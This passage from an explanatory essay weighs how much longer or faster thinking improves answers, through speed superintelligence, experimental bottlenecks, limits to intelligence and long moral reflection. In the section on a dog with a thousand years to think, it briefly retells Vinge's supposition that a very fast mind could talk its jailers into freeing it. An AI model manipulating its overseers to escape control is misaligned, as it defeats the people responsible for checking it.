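| Work for each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings if the thinker's speed stays fixed | Time if speed doubles with ability |
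|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 113 years | 3.8 years |
| 2 times | 1,023 years | 10 years |
| 3 times | 29,524 years | 113 years |

Every row has diminishing returns to work, but progress in the last column still accelerates when the multiple is below 2 and slows when it is above 2.

Thorstad's semiconductor figures imply a multiple well below 2. If chips doubled in capacity every two years, there were about 21 doublings between 1971 and 2014. The work per doubling rose eighteenfold over that period, so each doubling took about 14% more work than the one before. If every doubling of chip capacity had also doubled the researchers' speed, progress would have accelerated rapidly.

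But this makes the big assumption that the whole research process would speed up. Thorstad points out that if 10% of a process can't go any faster, the whole can never run more than ten times as fast. Suppose this part consists of building and testing chips, and that it grows by 14% with each doubling, like the rest of the work. The tenth doubling would then take about four months, rather than the roughly two days it would take if everything sped up. Progress would still be much faster than with ordinary researchers, but it would eventually slow down.

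The evolutionary evidence is also incomplete, because it concerns better brains and nobody knows how difficult each improvement was to evolve. The mathematical results of 2026 do not settle the dispute either. They show thought producing tools for further thought, but only over two or three rounds, which is too few to tell whether the rounds were getting easier or harder.

### Small advantages and fresh problems

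Even when more thought improves results only slightly, it can be worthwhile if small improvements have large effects. Gwern makes this objection to Naam and Myhrvold, whose reasoning requires that solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly larger rewards, and that slightly larger rewards have only small long-term consequences. Gwern considers both claims doubtful or false.

Some problems keep rewarding more thought because small advantages can accumulate. In a contest with no draws, a player with a 55% chance of winning each round wins a majority of 101 rounds 84% of the time and a majority of 1,001 rounds 99.9% of the time. Similarly, an investor who earns 7% a year instead of 6% ends up with 2.6 times as much money after a century.

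Extra thought is less valuable in a contest if the opponent also thinks longer, since the improvements may cancel out. Two companies can each spend years perfecting their bids for a contract that only one can win. Sometimes the rules also keep an advantage from producing a win, as when a chess player has the better position but the game is still drawn. Gwern's point is strongest where one side can think much more than the other and the contest has many rounds.

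Thinkers can also avoid diminishing returns by switching problems. On October 6, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results at once, 706 by Williams's count and 722 by Häggström's. If the value of work on a problem grows with the square root of the time spent on it, 100 hours on one problem are worth 10 points, but one hour on each of 100 similar problems is worth 100. This works only while comparable problems remain and, for threshold problems, only if an hour is enough to get a result. It doesn't help someone who needs one particular answer, such as a patient waiting for a treatment for a rare disease.

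## Would a mind with subjective centuries find far better answers?

That patient might hope for a mind fast enough to give the disease a century of thought by the end of the week. Its treatment might be better than one good doctors could devise in a year, but how much better depends on what the extra thought achieves and how much of the work is thinking.

### The case for fast minds

Bostrom's simplest example of a speed superintelligence is a whole brain emulation, a working software copy of a human brain, running on fast hardware. Milan's *On the potential of superfast minds* reproduces the passage from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). At 10,000 times human speed, the emulation could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in half a day. At a million times, it could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. That figure is about right, since eight hours multiplied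 by a million is 913 years of thinking without sleep.

To such a mind, the outside world would almost stand still. Bostrom imagines a friend dropping a teacup, which a mind running at 10,000 times human speed could watch fall for several hours. (A cup dropped from waist height lands in under half a second, so a little over an hour is closer.)

Yudkowsky and Soares derive the same factor of 10,000 from hardware in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of If Anyone Builds It. Transistors can switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times a second. If reproducing the effect of one neural spike takes 1,000 sequential transistor operations, a transistor that switches a billion times a second could reproduce the effect of a million spikes a second, 10,000 times as many as the neuron produces.

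They present this as an illustration of what existing chips make physically possible, and we can't infer from it how fast a capable AI will run in practice. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, estimated in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that AI systems read and wrote at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. At 100 times human speed, a century of thought would take a year. Amodei added that larger models had slowed these systems down about as much as better chips had sped them up.

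Yudkowsky and Soares also rely on more than speed. They describe minds that could copy themselves, share experiences and think better than people, and they argue that a large lead in just one or two such respects might bring a decisive advantage. *Think Twice* comes closer to a claim about speed alone. A mind running at ten million times human speed could experience as much time as has passed since the founding of Rome in about two hours, and *Think Twice* calls it absurd, at least at first impression, to suppose that such speed would make little difference to science.

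### The million-dollar bet at higher speeds

The earlier million-dollar bet can show what speed is worth. At ordinary speed, the thinker gives up $50,000 for each year of thought and should stop after 3.3 years. By then the chance of being right is 59%, and the maximum possible is 95%.

Now suppose the mind runs *s* times as fast and thought still costs only calendar time. Each subjective year then costs $50,000/*s*, and the best thinking time, in subjective years, becomes

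*t* = ln(1.26*s*) / 0.07

| Speed | Subjective years of thought | Calendar time | Chance of being right | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 3.3 years | 59% | $21,000 |
| 10 | 36 | 3.6 years | 91% | $648,000 |
| 100 | 69 | 8 months | 94.6% | $858,000 |
| 1,000 | 102 | 5 weeks | 94.96% | $894,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 201 | under 2 hours | just under 95% | $900,000 |

The first thousandfold speed-up cuts the chance of being wrong from 41% to about 5%, because thinking now takes so little time that the thinker can get nearly all the improvement the problem allows. A further thousandfold speed-up adds about 99 more subjective years of thought but raises the chance of being right by less than 0.04 of a percentage point. It also delivers the answer in two hours instead of five weeks, which might matter much more to the patient than the extra accuracy.

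The first speed-up helps more the further people are from the ceiling when they stop. If the thinker learned ten times as fast per year of thought, the best stopping point at ordinary speed would already give a 91% chance of being right, and no speed-up could add more than four percentage points.

The calculation also assumes that thinking faster makes each thought cheaper. For an AI, though, a subjective hour takes the same amount of computation however fast the hardware runs. If that computation costs $50,000 per subjective year and calendar time is free, the mind should stop after 3.3 subjective years at any speed, with the same 59% chance of being right. A thousandfold speed-up would only let it finish sooner, in 29 hours.

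When thinking costs both salary and computation, the cost of computation eventually limits how long it is worth continuing, however fast the thinker is. Suppose computation costs $10,000 per subjective year. Even an infinitely fast thinker should then stop after 26 subjective years, with an 88% chance of being right. Cheaper computation would justify thinking for longer than that, but greater speed alone would not.

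A fast mind would also have other things to think about. Sandberg (2018) points out in *There is plenty of time at the bottom* that the faster a mind is, the more it gives up by spending a calendar hour on one task, because it could do more with that hour. A mind that could spend a subjective century on one question within a week might therefore have better uses for the week.

### A dog with a thousand years to think

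In the bet, any thinker who keeps going will approach a 95% chance of being right, but some thinkers may have a much lower ceiling. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge used the term "weak superhumanity" for a mind that is equivalent to a human one but runs faster. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he invited readers to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed, and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight.

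Most people would say no. A dog makes no progress on an algebra problem, however long it thinks. Vinge thought that most speculation about superintelligence imagined fast minds, and that better minds would be profoundly different. But he thought fast minds could still be powerful. He argued that a prisoner who thought a million times as fast as the jailers could, over years of subjective time, come up with advice that led them to set the prisoner free. At that speed, a subjective year lasts 32 seconds.

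Humans may be able to work out much more than the comparison suggests. Unlike a dog, a person with pencil and paper can follow any step-by-step procedure, even one they don't understand. In principle, someone could do the calculations of a far more intelligent machine by hand. This has little practical value, though, because they would need the program, which is the hard part to produce, and the calculations would take too long. If a language model needs 100 billion arithmetic operations to produce one token, a person doing one operation a second would complete about 3% of the first token in a century.

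People with brains much like ours went from stone tools to spacecraft, which is some reason for optimism about long human thought. But that took many generations, who experimented constantly and could start afresh when their elders were stuck. A single mind thinking alone for 10,000 subjective years would have neither the experiments nor the new people.

People in online discussions of AI have made a more specific argument against long thought. If one person solves a problem in a month and a less capable person fails for 20 years, the second person seems unlikely to succeed if given another 20. The earlier model of a mathematician who doesn't know whether a problem is within reach can be used to estimate the chance. Suppose the problem has a 50% chance of being within reach and, if it is, a 10% chance of being solved each year. The chance of a solution in the first 20 years is 44%. After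 20 years of failure, the chance is about 10% over the next 20 years, and only 11% with unlimited time.

One reply is that going from 20 years to 40 is only one doubling. If returns are logarithmic, the relevant comparison is between roughly 100 months and 10,000, which nobody has lived long enough to test. People who stay with one problem for decades also tend to be unusually able, so we rarely see what less able people would achieve by persisting.

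These replies make it harder to learn from human lives, but they give little reason to expect success. The calculation assumes that the thinker has the same abilities every year. Someone who spends ten years learning a new branch of mathematics may have better prospects in year 21 than in year 1, but someone who keeps trying variations on the same idea probably won't. A mind with centuries to think would need a way to keep learning.

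The argument also applies only to minds less capable than the person who took a month. A copy of that person running at 10,000 times human speed would solve the problem in about four minutes.

### When experiments take most of the time

Kelly argues against "thinkism" on the grounds that many problems also need work in the physical world, however capable the thinker. The Technium gives the example of particle physics, where physicists 1,000 times as smart as today's would still learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Thinking faster also doesn't make cells grow or divide faster. A computer can simulate a cell quickly, but testing the simulation against real cells takes calendar time.

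He later restated the argument in *The Thinkism Fallacy*, which adds that imagination and persistence sometimes matter more than intelligence in science. A tireless machine would find it easy to persist, but if persistence means repeating an experiment until it works, thinking faster wouldn't make the experiments run faster.

Even in the scenario that Kelly set out to rebut, most of the time is spent on manufacturing and delivery. An AI takes a few hours to work out how to design artificial proteins, orders some from online laboratories, and receives them by courier two days later.

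Yudkowsky and Soares accept that thinking a thousand times as fast won't necessarily let a civilization develop technology a thousand times as fast. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, from If Anyone Builds It, compares this to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the trip still takes an hour and 12 minutes, so it is only 2.5 times as fast.

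In general, if thinking takes up a fraction *f* of a project's duration and becomes *s* times as fast, the whole project becomes

1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*)

times as fast. Computer scientists know this arithmetic as Amdahl's law.

| Share of the project spent thinking | Thought 10 times as fast | Thought 1,000 times as fast | Infinitely fast thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.37 | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
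| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

If thinking takes 30% of a project's time, even infinitely fast thought would make the project only 1.43 times as fast, and a tenfold speed-up in thinking would achieve most of that gain. Thinking may take close to 100% of the time for a proof in pure mathematics, but it takes a much smaller share of a drug trial.

A fast mind would also have trouble perceiving and acting. Sandberg points out that a sensor that samples more often collects less light or sound in each sample, until random noise hides the signal. A mind running at 10,000 times human speed would receive a ten-thousandth as much light per subjective second as we do. If it used a robot arm that takes a second to reach a test tube, it would wait nearly three subjective hours. Small, nearby equipment would respond faster, which may be enough for some kinds of chemistry but wouldn't make a patient recover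 sooner.

### Can better thinking replace experiments?

The formula assumes the experiments stay the same while thinking gets faster. Yudkowsky and Soares's main reply is that a better thinker would change the experiments.

They list several ways to spend less time on experiments. Old data may already contain the answer. A quicker test may be just as reliable as a slow one, and one complicated experiment can replace several simple ones if the thinker can untangle the results. A researcher can also build faster equipment, or ask a laboratory for a single bacterium with the genetic instructions for every drug on a list instead of ordering each drug separately. Sometimes a researcher can skip the test by building a device that works whichever guess is right.

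Another method is to run many quick, unreliable tests at the same time. If 25 independent tests are each right 70% of the time, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. This only works if the tests are independent. If all 25 use mice, and the drug works in mice but not in people, they will all give the same wrong answer.

Suppose a ten-year project consists of three years of thinking and seven rounds of experiments, each lasting a year and depending on the results of the last. Infinitely fast thought would cut the project to seven years. If better thought also reduced the number of rounds to two, the project would take two years, a fivefold speedup. With one round, the speedup would be tenfold. A hundredfold speedup would require getting all the necessary results from one experiment lasting about five weeks.

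Yudkowsky and Soares cite the Human Genome Project as evidence that people can work around such bottlenecks. It finished two years ahead of its 15-year schedule and $300 million below its $3 billion budget. They note that the project mapped most of the genome in its last two years, using better methods and equipment. Finishing in 13 years instead of 15 is a modest gain. The late acceleration is more impressive, but it came after years of work on the technology, some of which required its own experiments.

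Their other example is Einstein, who predicted in 1911 that the sun's gravity would bend starlight. Astronomers confirmed this during an eclipse in 1919. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the eight-year wait hardly mattered, because his finished theory of 1915 already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory couldn't. The 1915 theory also doubled his original figure for the bending, so he had corrected the prediction before anyone tested it.

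Mercury also shows how thought can go wrong. In 1846 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to work out where an unknown planet should be, and observers found Neptune there. In 1859 he explained Mercury's oddity the same way, by proposing another unseen planet, which people named Vulcan but which doesn't exist. A thinker as good as Einstein might have doubted the theory of gravity instead, but an extra planet was a reasonable guess at the time, and it took observation to rule it out.

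*Think Twice* points to inventions that came long after people had everything they needed to make them. The ancient Egyptians could have built hot-air balloons, but the first recorded flight with people was in 1783. Lenses are at least 2,700 years old, but microscopes and telescopes arrived only in the last few centuries. Around 100 BC, someone in the Greek world built the Antikythera mechanism, an astronomical calculator with about 30 bronze gears. Over a thousand years passed before anyone made anything as complex.

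These cases suggest that more thought could produce a lot from knowledge we already have. But hindsight makes the right combinations look obvious. A thinker in ancient Egypt would have faced an enormous number of combinations of known materials, nearly all of them useless, and would often have had to build something to learn whether a combination worked. We also can't tell how much of the delay came from a lack of ideas rather than a lack of money, interest or skilled workers.

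*Think Twice* also argues that experiments can go faster. It describes a robotic system that carries out 1,536 chemical experiments at once, using 23 billionths of a liter of each compound. It also makes a rough guess that innovation ran at three or four times its normal rate during the Second World War. Most of that increase came from far more government funding and more people working on research.

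### Amodei's limiting factors

In his essay, Amodei tries to work out how much faster research could go by applying the economic idea of marginal returns to intelligence. A laboratory waiting for cells to grow gains little from a smarter scientist, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. Besides the speed of the physical world, he lists four limits: missing data, chaotic systems, laws and human habits, and the laws of physics.

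He expects intelligence to find ways around many of these limits over time. He estimates that more than half of the progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or the number of experiments. Some of the discoveries could also have come much earlier. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a general tool for editing genes.

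Amodei therefore guesses that AI could increase the rate of such discoveries at least tenfold, fitting 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. He is open to the idea of 1,000 years' progress in the same period, but very skeptical of 100 years' progress in one year. The first is at least as fast on average, but it leaves more time for experiments that depend on the results of earlier ones. If the longest chain of dependent experiments takes three years, its result can't arrive within one year. In ten years, a large enough laboratory could finish thousands of such chains side by side.

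Better answers can also be quicker to test. Amodei blames much of the slowness of clinical trials on drugs that barely work, because it takes many patients to distinguish a small benefit from chance. The number needed falls roughly with the square of the effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. The first mRNA vaccines against COVID worked very well, and regulators approved them in nine months. But even an excellent drug against aging may need decades of observation. Amodei notes that researchers might double the human lifespan within ten years without yet knowing it.

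A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* doubts that anyone can be confident such bottlenecks are fixed, since AI may put more intellectual work into them than our civilization has put into any topic so far. That is a good reason not to set a firm upper limit on progress, but it gives little reason to expect that any particular bottleneck will be overcome, and the work needed could differ greatly between a slow laboratory procedure and a process as long as human aging.

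### How close are people to the limit?

Amodei's argument assumes that minds can become much more capable than ours. In March 2026 the AI researcher François Chollet questioned this in a series of posts quoted by Noahpinion. He described intelligence as a "conversion ratio" with an upper bound. On this view, making a mind more intelligent is like making a ball rounder, which hardly matters once the ball is nearly spherical. Chollet thinks smart individuals are still somewhat below the bound. He grants that machines will have other advantages, such as speed and perfect memory, but says people can get most of these from computers and other tools.

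How much this limits a superintelligence depends on how close people already are to the optimum. If people extract 90% of the useful information from what they see, a perfect mind would extract only a ninth more. If they extract 10%, it would extract ten times as much. Chollet's posts, at least as quoted, give no measurement of this percentage. Alex Towell, a blogger, argues in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* that Chollet is right that intelligence can't be measured on a single scale, as height can, but mostly wrong about the rest.

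The economist Noah Smith, who writes Noahpinion, takes the idea seriously and had suggested something similar a year earlier. He wrote that talking to the mathematician Terence Tao about mathematics is like talking to a superhuman, but asking Tao where to have lunch would be like asking any smart person. AI might similarly surpass everyone at mathematics but never become much better than thoughtful people at recommending a restaurant.

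But Smith thinks machines could transform the economy even if Chollet is right. Unlike people, machines can be built whenever companies can afford more of them. Machines could also learn skills that nobody can write down. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its biggest bump would be a millimeter high. According to Smith, no single person there knows how to make them, because the employees each know different parts of a countless set of small techniques. An AI with sensors throughout a factory could gather such techniques much faster. Smith also expects AI to exploit what he calls cloud laws, and doubts that groups of humans with ordinary computers could do the same.

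These advantages come mainly from quantity, memory and access to data. They are good reasons to expect machines to be useful, but they don't show that a single mind would find a much better answer by thinking about the same evidence for a century.

In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala replies more directly to the idea that people are near the limit. Sotala accepts that returns to intelligence probably diminish sharply at some point, but sees no reason for that point to be the human level. The width of the birth canal, the brain's energy needs and the speed of nerve signals all restrict our brains, but they have nothing to do with how much a better brain could achieve.

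Such a mind would likely improve on human working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once. Sotala cites the psychologist Gary Klein's finding that people's mental simulations usually involve no more than about three causes and six steps. One professor predicted fairly accurately how Poland's economy would respond to the end of socialism using only inflation, unemployment and the exchange rate. He overestimated how quickly unemployment would rise, probably because he expected the government to close factories more ruthlessly than it did. A mind that could handle thousands of factors might have included the government's reluctance, but it would still have had to judge how much this mattered.

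Sotala also cites a long-running study of very able young people in the United States. About 1% of the general population held a patent, compared with 3.8% of the lowest quarter of those in the top 1% of ability and 7.5% of the highest quarter. In a group selected for ability found in one person in 10,000, 19% did. So greater ability seems to keep helping well above the average. But small differences in ability can lead to large differences in success when people compete for the same positions, and family background and opportunity may explain part of the pattern. The study also doesn't show what happens beyond the human range.

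Sotala's discussion of feedback may be the part of his analysis most relevant to a mind with centuries to spare. Practice makes people reliably skilled in some occupations, such as weather forecasting and chess, but experience helps much less in others, such as intelligence analysis and clinical psychology, because people there seldom get quick, clear evidence of whether they were right. A thinker who practiced for a century without feedback could keep repeating the same mistakes.

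Sotala replies that a mind can get feedback from records. Chess players improve by covering up a grandmaster's next move, predicting it and then checking. An AI could do the same with recorded conversations, old forecasts and scientific papers. He doubts that needing to interact with the world would slow its learning much in fields such as mathematics and software security, but he accepts that physics would probably need new experiments.

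However, a fixed archive becomes less useful the more a thinker relies on it. Suppose it contains 20 past cases with yes-or-no outcomes. A mind that tries a million random rules should expect about one of them to fit all 20 by luck. It can guard against this by setting some cases aside, but each time it uses those cases to choose between rules, they become less of an independent test. A fast thinker would use up a small archive quickly and then have to wait for new cases.

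### Speed, copies and quality

Bostrom distinguishes speed superintelligence from two other kinds. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and a quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people in practice can't do at all. The three kinds bring different benefits, even when they use the same amount of computation.

A faster thinker can finish a long chain of reasoning before the storm arrives or the patient dies, when a later answer might be worthless. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, argues that a fast mind can generally do anything a comparable group can, by working through the parts one after another. A person sped up tenfold would find a fact on the internet ten times as fast, while ten people searching separately would find it only a little sooner than one.

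Copies help most when a task divides into independent parts. In Sandberg's example, a single processor needs about a million steps to add a million numbers. Enough processors can add all the pairs of numbers at once, then all the pairs of sums, and reach the total after 20 rounds. Calculating how three planets move under one another's gravity doesn't divide this way, because each step depends on the one before. Copies of one mind may also share its blind spots, which a vote among them won't reveal.

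Human science is the closest thing to an experiment with large numbers of minds. A reader commenting on the guide reports that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He guesses that the number of scientists rose by about as much, which would mean total output stayed flat. He blames poor organization and limited attention, since no scientist can read more than a tiny share of what the others write.

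Another commenter, who worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, thinks the easy discoveries have already been made. The first graphene experiments needed little more than a flake and a few wires, but within years a publishable result needed several materials stacked with extreme precision. This commenter also doubts that science would keep its present pace if it shrank to the size it had in the 1700s. Lists of significant advances are a poor measure of progress because historians tend to pick a similar number of highlights for each period, however much was discovered. AI copies that share memories might do better than people if attention is the bottleneck, but they will face the same hard problems if the easy ones are gone.

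Better thinking can raise the highest achievable chance of being right. In the million-dollar bet, a mind running at a thousand times human speed is still wrong about 5% of the time, and another thousandfold speed-up barely changes that. Suppose a better mind notices things in the evidence that the first one misses, and this raises the limit from 95% to 99%. At the same speed, it would be wrong about 1% of the time, a fifth as often.

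The computation needed for such an improvement is harder to estimate. The LessWrong post *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* estimates that the human range of about 90 IQ points corresponds to roughly a hundredfold difference in effective training computation. Each tenfold increase would then add about 45 points, and an IQ of 3,000 would require around 10⁶⁴ times as much computation as an average person's, which the post suggests may be physically impossible. IQ scores compare people with one another, though, so they have no clear meaning that far outside the human range. A modest increase in IQ might also be enough to solve problems that nobody can solve now.

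Bostrom thinks each kind of superintelligence could eventually create the others. A fast mind might spend its first century designing a better mind instead of studying the patient's disease. This would be like improving the brain of Vinge's dog before speeding it up. How far the mind got would depend on whether each improvement made the next one easier, and on how long it took to build and test the new design.

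## Would centuries of reflection make a mind wiser?

A mind that set out to design a better one would first have to decide what counts as better, and greater intelligence might not be enough to decide that. People often say this takes wisdom, but they use the word for several abilities. A wise person may have good judgment in practical affairs, such as when to settle a lawsuit or whom to trust with money. They may have good answers to philosophical and moral questions. Or they may know what is worth wanting, unlike someone who pursues a promotion for thirty years and then dislikes the job.

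Longer thought could improve a mind's practical judgment, its philosophy, or its choice of what to want without improving the other two, because different things correct mistakes in each. Events expose bad practical judgment, often within a few years. Usually only arguments can expose mistakes in philosophy. It isn't clear that anything outside a person could show that they had made a mistake in deciding what to want.

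### Judgment and experience

Practical judgment grows mainly with experience. Florida State University's *At What Age are Workers too Old?* explains that chess players need a decade or more to learn the patterns that let experts consider only a few promising moves. As a result, they peak in their thirties and forties, after raw mental ability has peaked.

Outside games, feedback takes longer. A manager may need a year to find out whether a new employee was a good choice. A mind running at 10,000 times human speed would wait 10,000 subjective years to find out. Its judgment would probably stop improving once it had learned what it could from past cases, and improve again only as new results came in.

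Such a mind might also become set in its ways. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson imagines a society of software copies of human brains, some running up to a thousand times as fast as people. He suggests that the copies would become less flexible with subjective age, even on hardware that never wears out, much as a large program gets harder to change after years of patches.

Evidence from people can't settle whether centuries of reflection would make a mind wiser, because people's brains age as they gain experience. The Center for Retirement Research's *Inside the Minds of Older Workers* describes a 2009 study that asked young and old air traffic controllers, and young and old people who weren't controllers, to reroute two simulated planes on a collision course. The young controllers did best, taking six seconds. A mind running as software could avoid the biological part of aging,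 and if it became rigid, it could restart from an earlier copy. But that copy would lack whatever the later version had learned and hadn't managed to write down.

### The case for a long reflection

The best-known proposal for centuries of moral thought concerns a whole civilization. In *The Precipice* (2020), quoted in *For A Deep Reflection*, Toby Ord suggests that humanity first make itself safe from extinction and similar disasters, then take its time to work out what it truly wants, and only afterward make choices it can't undo. He calls the middle phase the Long Reflection.

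In interviews collected in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), the philosopher William MacAskill imagined perhaps ten billion people spending 10,000 years debating what is valuable, and elsewhere suggested a million years. He compared this to a person spending a few minutes choosing a career. If civilization lasts a billion years, 10,000 years is the same share of it as about seven hours of an 80-year life.

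MacAskill mainly argues that people have been confident of terrible things. Aristotle was brilliant and took morality seriously, yet he defended slavery, arguing that some people's good lives depended on it. We are probably making mistakes that later generations will find as shocking. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, MacAskill listed the abolition of slavery, feminism, liberalism and democracy as huge gains. They came more than two thousand years after Aristotle, so a few centuries without moral progress wouldn't show that no more was possible.

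Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that a powerful AI should predict the results of such growth instead of waiting for it. The AI would act on the wishes people would have if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they hope to be and had spent longer growing up together, as far as those wishes agreed. For example, suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. The AI can give him box B, because he would agree once he looked inside.

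Other predictions reach so far that Fred's present self wouldn't understand them. Yudkowsky wanted distant future selves to have more power to forbid than to command. If they had an 80% chance of prizing cheesecake for reasons we can't grasp, the AI shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop us from destroying what we have. (Within two days, he had decided that such rules might not belong in the AI's starting instructions.)

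### Why philosophers agree so little

Philosophers have already reflected for more than two thousand years. In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, Chalmers (2014) measures their progress by convergence, or how much agreement has grown on the questions philosophers considered big at the start of a period. He and David Bourget surveyed philosophers at 99 leading departments in 2009, and about 47% of the roughly 2,000 recipients replied, but he had no survey from 1809 for comparison.

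| Question | Leading answer | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Is there an external world that we can know about? | Yes | 82% |
| Is there a god? | No | 73% |
| Can free will exist if earlier causes determine everything? | Yes | 59% |
| Is the mind entirely physical? | Yes | 57% |
| Are there objective moral facts? | Yes | 56% |
| What makes actions right? | Duties and rules | 26% |

The leading answer had less than 60% support on 23 of the 30 questions in the survey. Chalmers compares the 23 problems that David Hilbert set for mathematicians in 1900 with the questions in Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). By the time Chalmers wrote, mathematicians had clearly solved about ten of Hilbert's problems and partly solved seven, but philosophers had not reached universal agreement on any of Russell's questions.

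Chalmers's explanation is that philosophical arguments nearly always rest on a premise that opponents can reject without giving up much else. Suppose someone believes that it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, that it is fine to buy the suit instead of donating the money to save a distant child, and that the two cases don't differ morally. At least one of these beliefs must be false, but logic doesn't determine which. More argument tends to produce what Chalmers calls "sophisticated disagreement", in which each side develops a version of its view that survives the objections.

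He doesn't conclude that the effort was wasted. Philosophers have ruled out many simple theories and understand the remaining ones better. If opinion has moved toward the truth, perhaps 10% to 20% more of them are now right about the big questions of 1809.

Future progress is harder to judge. Peter van Inwagen and Colin McGinn think humans aren't intelligent enough to answer these questions, in which case a faster human mind would fail too. Chalmers considers it equally possible that major progress begins only past some level of philosophical sophistication. Philosophy would then be like a proof that needs several breakthroughs, and we could infer little about later progress from centuries of slow progress.

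Disagreement among philosophers doesn't prove that a mind thinking alone would fail, since it wouldn't have to persuade anyone. But it would face the same doubtful premises as philosophers do, and might have to choose between them by how plausible each one seemed.

### Drifting and settling too early

Suppose each year of reflection shifts a thinker's views by a random amount, typically one unit. Some of the shifts cancel out, so the typical distance from the starting point grows with the square root of time. It reaches 10 units after a century and 100 after 10,000 years. If contact with the world removes 10% of the accumulated deviation each year, the typical distance instead levels off at

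1 / √(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 2.3 units

however long the thinker continues. Even weak correction can therefore make a great difference, provided it is regular and pushes in the right direction.

*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* warns that a society devoted to reflection would lose this correction. War and commerce punish people who misunderstand the world. Without that pressure, ideas might spread because they are fun to believe or make believers look good. Among its examples is Japan, which it says produced no great advance during its centuries of near isolation.

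Japanese mathematics is a counterexample. Seki Takakazu described determinants in 1683, about ten years before Leibniz did in Europe. But mathematicians can check their results without foreign trade or war, so his success doesn't show that isolated moral thought would do as well.

Winning a war is also a poor test of moral truth. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* accepts this, but argues that practical work trains people to reason carefully about everything else. MacAskill would let people move freely between societies, since their choices are some evidence of where life is better. But those choices could mislead too, because people might leave a society that raises children for a slightly happier one that doesn't, even though the childless society couldn't survive without newcomers.

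Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, asked MacAskill whether past moral progress might have been a lucky random walk that another thousand years could undo. MacAskill replied that many forces act on what people believe, so moral change isn't generally random. That answers the simplest version of the worry, but forces other than good arguments could push beliefs the wrong way.

Reflection can also settle too early. Suppose an urn contains one red ball and one blue, and someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same color. The balls could represent arguments for two moral outlooks, considered by a thinker who finds new arguments more convincing when they fit the old ones. After 100 draws, the share of red will typically change by no more than about five percentage points, however long the process continues. But the first few draws largely determine the final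 share, and every share was equally likely at the start.

The thinker's changes of mind would become smaller and smaller, as they would if the thinker were approaching the right answer. Repeating the whole reflection from the beginning could show that the thinker was not, because each attempt would end with a different answer.

### When reflection changes the goal

For questions about what to want, it is unclear whether any of those endings would be a mistake. *On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) examines the theory that people should value whatever an idealized version of them would value, perhaps one who knows all the facts, reasons perfectly and has unlimited time.

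Carlsmith objects that there are many ways to idealize a person. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods or errors of logic, but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist might call this brainwashing before reading the novel, but would afterward think they had learned something important. Even someone who read every book might end up with different values depending on which they read first, and the facts alone wouldn't determine which order was correct.

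Asking what a person would choose after ideal reflection doesn't help, because that assumes we already know which kind of reflection is ideal. The final self's approval of the process isn't enough either, because someone could be brainwashed into caring only about paperclips and still be glad it had happened.

A return curve also requires a fixed scale of quality, but reflection can change the values that set the scale. Suppose the family studies its timetable for a century and comes to care only about elegant connections. Its final plan might score 98 by its new standards and 30 by its old ones, so whether the plan improved depends on which standards we use.

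Carlsmith finds no natural stopping point for reflection either. If ten copies of a person should think for a thousand years, it is hard to say why a hundred copies shouldn't think for a billion.

Nearly every path of reflection may still lead to some of the same conclusions. Carlsmith doubts that many of his possible idealized selves would want to torture cats or eat as many bricks as possible. He suggests treating these selves as advisers, but accepts that the choice remains his own. He trusts them less as they become harder to understand, much as Yudkowsky gives less authority to more distant selves. Judged by the person's present values, the early gains from correcting mistakes like Fred's are fairly safe, but later gains are increasingly uncertain.

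### Is there a ceiling to approach?

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If they are right, moral reflection has a ceiling that is the same for everyone, although people may approach it slowly or never get close. Chalmers has argued that someone who knew all the fundamental empirical facts and reasoned ideally could know every truth, including the philosophical ones. But he has some sympathy with anti-realism about ethics, and if anti-realism is correct, there may be no moral truths of this kind to find.

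Anti-realists think that what is valuable depends on the attitudes of those who value it. On this view, reflection can still help people who are wrong about the facts or want incompatible things. But the limit on how much it can help may differ from person to person, and if Carlsmith is right, some people's present attitudes don't determine where that limit is.

MacAskill hopes that well-informed people with vast amounts of time would converge on the correct morality if there is one. If they didn't, he would become more doubtful that one exists. Whether they converged would be reasonable evidence but not decisive, since they could agree because they share a bias, or disagree about a real fact because the question is too hard for them.

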